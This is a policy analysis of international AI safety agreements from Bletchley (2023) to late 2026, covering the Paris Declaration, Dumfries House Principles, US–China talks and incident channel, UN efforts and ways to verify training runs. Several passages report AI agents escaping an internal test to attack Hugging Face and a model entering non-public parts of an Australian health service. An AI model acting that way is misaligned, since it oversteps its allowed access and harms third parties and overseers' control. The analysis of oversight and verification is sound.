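- **Who is missing?** One absent developer or state can matter more than fifty present ones.
- **How does anyone check compliance?** A party that reports on itself can leave out what it likes.
- **What does leaving cost?** If the answer is a day of bad publicity, the text will hold only while it is convenient.

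### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate but accepted no specific obligations. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but China did not join the ministers' statement.

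The agenda then widened from safety to include economic growth and access to AI. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, including both the United States and China. That was enough countries to pass the tipping point, but the declaration set voluntary aims for sharing the benefits of AI, and it is hard to think of anything a developer could do that would clearly violate it.

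### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a text much closer to the concerns of Bletchley. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments signed: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.

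*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. It omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Late signatures may explain part of the difference, since the declaration remains open.

The verbs in the declaration show how firm each duty is.

| Party | What it "commits" to | What it only "recognises" or "acknowledges" |
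|---|---|---|
| Developers | Disclosing models' abilities, limits and known risks; having ways to shut a model down, including in training and internal use | The danger that users strip the safeguards from open-weight models; the need for monitoring and testing inside the company |
| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | The need for laws on who answers for large-scale damage |
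| Everyone | A common framework for evaluating models; sharing information on incidents | The value of agreeing how to classify incidents |

Developers also promise to support outside evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare developers.

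The promise about shutdown is the most concrete. It applies to models that a company is still training or using internally, which European law may not cover. But OpenAI was already able to halt its tests before the attack on Hugging Face and did not, so a rule requiring a halt after certain alerts would have helped more than one requiring a shutdown switch.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the declaration is unenforceable. The text indeed has no penalties, no deadlines and, as Stanciuc notes, no shared limits on risk. But signatories do promise to comply with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the declaration can be only as strong as the law of the country where a developer operates. In France or the Netherlands, that law includes the AI Act, which has penalties. Britain has no general AI law, so the promise requires very little there.

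The missing signatories are at least as serious. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, though the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on the Dutch list, which includes no Chinese developer. Nichols (2026) points out in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it is also unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

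### Dumfries and Manchester

Google did sign a milder text a few weeks later. King Charles had invited AI developers to Dumfries House in Scotland, and after two months of negotiation several companies accepted ten principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among them. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts discussions on British and American affairs, drafted the text.

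The Dumfries House Principles commit developers to AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. They also cover fairness, human dignity, prudence and the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They probably cannot usefully do so, because an auditor cannot measure whether a model is honest by design. Every current model makes false statements at times, so an auditor could find all the signatories in breach or none of them, depending on how strictly they read the principles.

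Google has not explained here why it accepted one text and not the other. It may have objected to a clause in the Paris text, or it may still sign. But the pattern fits what Finnemore and Sikkink would predict, that companies wanting approval are more likely to make a promise when it commits them to less.

Britain hopes governments will accept something firmer. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to adopt the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

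Burnham had just received a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces a passage from the letter reporting evidence that AI companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models.

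This makes the timetable awkward, because the G20 summit is not until 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham's warning (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). If the lag stays at four to eight months, the best Chinese open-weight models could have passed today's American frontier by then.

The G20 has a great advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either country can block a text, and the Trump administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all. Britain might still get agreement on human control as a principle, because Chinese and American leaders already use those words, but incident reporting and independent checks would be much harder to agree on.

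Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of a law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes some sense, because a British law could do little about developers abroad. But Britain could pursue both by requiring incident reports now from companies that operate there, and it would then have a working example to present in Manchester.

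### Washington and Beijing, May to November 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in these months. Neither government has published a joint text on AI from the meetings, so the best evidence of what they agreed on is the overlap between their separate accounts.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the White House fact sheet; Bessent separately described a plan for a protocol on best practices | The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI |
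| Washington, September | A dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI, with the next round in November; a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | According to Bessent, humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for coordination on security risks and for AI to stay under human control |

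In May the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the US-China summit's results on aircraft, beef and soybeans but did not mention AI. Four days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that Washington promoted deals after the summit while Beijing promoted a doctrine. US Treasury Secretary Bessent did speak about AI, but as a matter of keeping models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

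The treasury secretary speaks for the United States on AI safety. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators on both sides were mainly coordinating the subject because they already met often. The first session of the US-China dialogue took place in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gives the dialogue a regular venue, but negotiators might trade concessions on AI safety for concessions on tariffs or export controls.

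The firmest result came in September, when the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House on both, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms them. China's Foreign Ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

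The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese statements kept calling it AI. The name matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious when only one side reports an agreement.

The American side also set limits immediately. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

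### What Bessent reported and Xinhua did not

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI, and called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. It does report that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control", which is compatible with Bessent's account but applies to AI in general, not just its military use.

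That one news report omits the agreement does not amount to a denial. Xi may have agreed in conversation and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one. The White House does not appear to have issued its own account of the point, and until one of the governments does, the agreement remains a claim by one official who was there.

Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

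Warships already carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor to choose the target. The first version would forbid this, while the third would permit it and would also allow drones to pick their own targets once a human has ordered the operation. The third is easier for two armed forces to accept, so it is probably nearer to what the leaders meant.

The word "involved" is weak too. If people approved each target that the Maven system proposed in Iran, the strike on the school in Minab would have satisfied all of Bessent's versions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

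In an older and better documented agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each wanted the rule anyway, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. That makes the norm fairly stable, but for the same reason the statement may not have changed either side's conduct.

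### What an alert would need

Public statements do not specify who would staff the U.S.-China incident channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found the same gaps in September. Neither government appears to have announced that the November round of talks took place, though officials may have counted the Shenzhen summit as that round.

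If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from American machines and could easily take it for the work of American intelligence. A prompt call over the channel to explain the accident might prevent retaliation.

But the US government could explain only what it knew. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the American official on the line would have had nothing useful to report in that time. A channel between governments can work only as fast as companies report incidents to their own government, and California's usual 15-day reporting deadline is far too slow.

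Each side also has reasons to stay quiet. An alert admits a mistake and may reveal what a secret model can do, and the other side may suspect that the "accident" was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, argues that the countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice. A short list of examples would be a good start, and it could include unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's government, banking or power systems. In one such incident in June, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service.

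### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue between the United States and China to remain modest, with technical experts regularly exchanging methods for testing models and reducing risks, but not bargaining. They would keep export controls and open-weight policy off the agenda. They cite the Geneva meeting of May 2024 as a warning. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion moved from AI risk to trade and politics.

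Others hope for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that put some limits on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation.

The modest approach suits precautions that each side would take on its own. Neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can design a virus, so each gains by learning a better test for that ability, whatever the other does with it. Sharing tests still requires some caution, because a good test of hacking ability can teach people how to hack.

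The approach is less useful for precautions that slow development, because exchanging testing manuals does little to create the trust that a stag hunt requires. MacCarthy and Schonander would reply that red lines can come later, after the experts have built some trust. That order is sensible, but nobody knows whether AI development will leave enough time to agree on red lines.

The next chance for progress on AI is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. RIA Novosti reported on 5 December, in *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), that Trump says Xi will attend. The two leaders still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the hosts had thinned out the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Any progress on AI is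 therefore more likely to come from their private meeting than from the G20 itself.

### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership but the least power over developers. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting, both limited to non-military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is for governments and others, and the Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

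The panel resembles the one that has assessed climate science since 1988. The AI panel could give small countries an account of AI risks that does not come from a developer or a rival power. But it needs companies to tell it what their unreleased models can do, whereas climate scientists could mostly study the atmosphere without permission. It also lacks the support of the United States, which was one of only two countries to vote against its members in February 2026, when 117 voted in favour.

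Governments had discussed autonomous weapons in a separate forum in Geneva for 13 years before agreeing on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026) that experts have two years to write a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

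This decision came a day after Bessent's interview. If Trump and Xi agree that humans must be involved in major military action, their diplomats now have a place to write that down and define its terms. Whether they try will be better evidence of the Shenzhen agreement than further television statements from Bessent.

### The texts side by side

| Text | How specific | Whom it binds | Who is missing | How anyone checks | What leaving costs |
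|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | General aims | Nobody in law | Companies | No method | Embarrassment |
| New Delhi, 2026 | General aims | Nobody in law | Few major states | No method | Embarrassment |
| Paris Declaration | Concrete on shutdown and disclosure, loose elsewhere | Nobody in law; nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | United States, China, Google, Meta | Published findings; outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Embarrassment; national law where it applies |
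| Dumfries House Principles | Very general | Companies, with unclear force | Governments | No known method | Embarrassment |
| Manchester Compact | A proposal without a final text | G20 members, if all agree | Perhaps the United States | Independent checks, if they survive negotiation | Unknown |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | Names a dialogue and a channel, with no threshold for alerts | Two governments | Companies; all other states | No method | Loss of the contact |
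| Shenzhen understanding | Three versions | Two leaders, by one official's account | All other states | No method | Little |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons | A mandate to write rules | Nobody yet | Few military powers | For the drafters to settle | Unknown |

Neither of the two critical states has joined the one text that sets fairly concrete duties for developers, and the texts both have accepted require little of anyone. This is not surprising, because negotiators often win signatures by removing detail. A vague text can still help if later meetings tighten it, as Seoul did for companies after Bletchley. The column on checking shows the least improvement, perhaps because it is hard to inspect another country's AI programme.

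### What inspectors could check

*Verification* is any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. It matters most for promises that would put a party at a disadvantage if it alone kept them.

Large training runs are the easiest target because they need so much hardware. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40% of that. The run then needs

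10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 70 million chip-hours. A data centre with 30,000 such chips would take some 96 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw about 42 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. A state can hide a laboratory in a basement, but hiding this is difficult.

| Object | What inspectors could check | What they could miss | Whose help they need |
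|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a factory made, who bought them and roughly where they are | Smuggled chips, old stock and secret production | Chip designers and manufacturers |
| Data centres | Location, size and power use, from satellites, grid records and visits | What the machines are computing; small or disguised sites | Owners and cloud companies |
| Training runs | The amount of computing and a sample of the calculations | Better methods, later fine-tuning and runs on undeclared chips | Developers |
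| Safeguards | Whether a given model passed a given test | How it behaves outside the test; changes made afterwards | Developers |

A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip could be by timing its reply. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go both ways. The method works only if the chip can prove its identity and its owner tolerates tracking. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained tracking functions, so Beijing would be very unlikely to accept such functions if they were purely American.

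The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so knowing where they are does not reveal how they are being used. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was processing. The developer would keep a log of its training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to check whether the fingerprints matched. A false log would probably fail this check. Inspectors would also track chip sales to make it hard to build up a large secret stock.

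No pair of rival states has tried this, and it would miss much of what worries people. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, so they can train a strong model without exceeding a limit on the size of training runs. A thief can quickly copy a finished model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, which nobody could have identified from its electricity use.

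Governments cannot do most of the work of verifying an AI agreement without companies. Satellites can find a data centre, but only the developer has the training log, and it will fear that sharing the log could expose trade secrets. American and Chinese officials would each have to compel their own companies to give access to inspectors, possibly including experts from the rival country.

### The chemical weapons precedent

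Chemical companies once faced a similar demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and now has 193 member states. Ordinary factories use some chemicals that can also go into weapons, so states must declare certain private plants, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit some of them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the body behind Responsible Care, helped American negotiators design inspections that protected trade secrets. Under *managed access*, for example, a plant can cover equipment unrelated to the treaty.

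The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from selling some chemicals to non-members, which gives countries a reason to join. By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could not verify what a state did not declare. In September 2017, they confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Members of the convention may demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

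The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took more than a decade to negotiate, is a good precedent for inspecting private companies without ruining them, but AI inspectors would be examining something very different. Sarin is illegal for anyone to use as a weapon and a chemist can identify it in a sample, whereas a frontier model is a legal product with mostly harmless uses, and no laboratory test can settle whether it is dangerous. Its owner can also copy it without a factory. An AI agreement would therefore have to limit quantities or conduct, such as the size of a training run or the steps a developer takes before one, and accept more doubt about the result.

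### What other countries can contribute

Countries without frontier developers cannot make this bargain, but they can develop testing methods for it. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models from several countries. The Paris signatories want an international network of such institutes to make results easier to compare. If testers in Britain, Japan and Canada use the same method, the United States and China could adopt it later without either appearing to accept the other's method.

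Some countries have leverage through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan, both Paris signatories, make machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Records of those sales would be among the best evidence of how many chips a country can produce. These governments have mostly followed American policy so far, and they would risk retaliation if they used their leverage against one side alone. They could instead offer the records to an inspectorate that treats both powers alike.

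Neutral places to hold talks and base inspectors also help. Chemical weapons inspectors are based in The Hague, and disarmament talks are held in Geneva. Neither the United States nor China would give its developers' training logs to the other's officials, but each might let inspectors from a third country examine them and report only whether the developer had kept to the limit.

Adding signatories helps less with AI than it did with landmines. Still, if sixty more governments signed the Paris Declaration, the norm would look stronger, and Google might find it harder to stay out because those governments are its customers. Their procurement contracts could also bind a supplier to the declaration's duties on disclosure and shutdown, even if its home government never signed.
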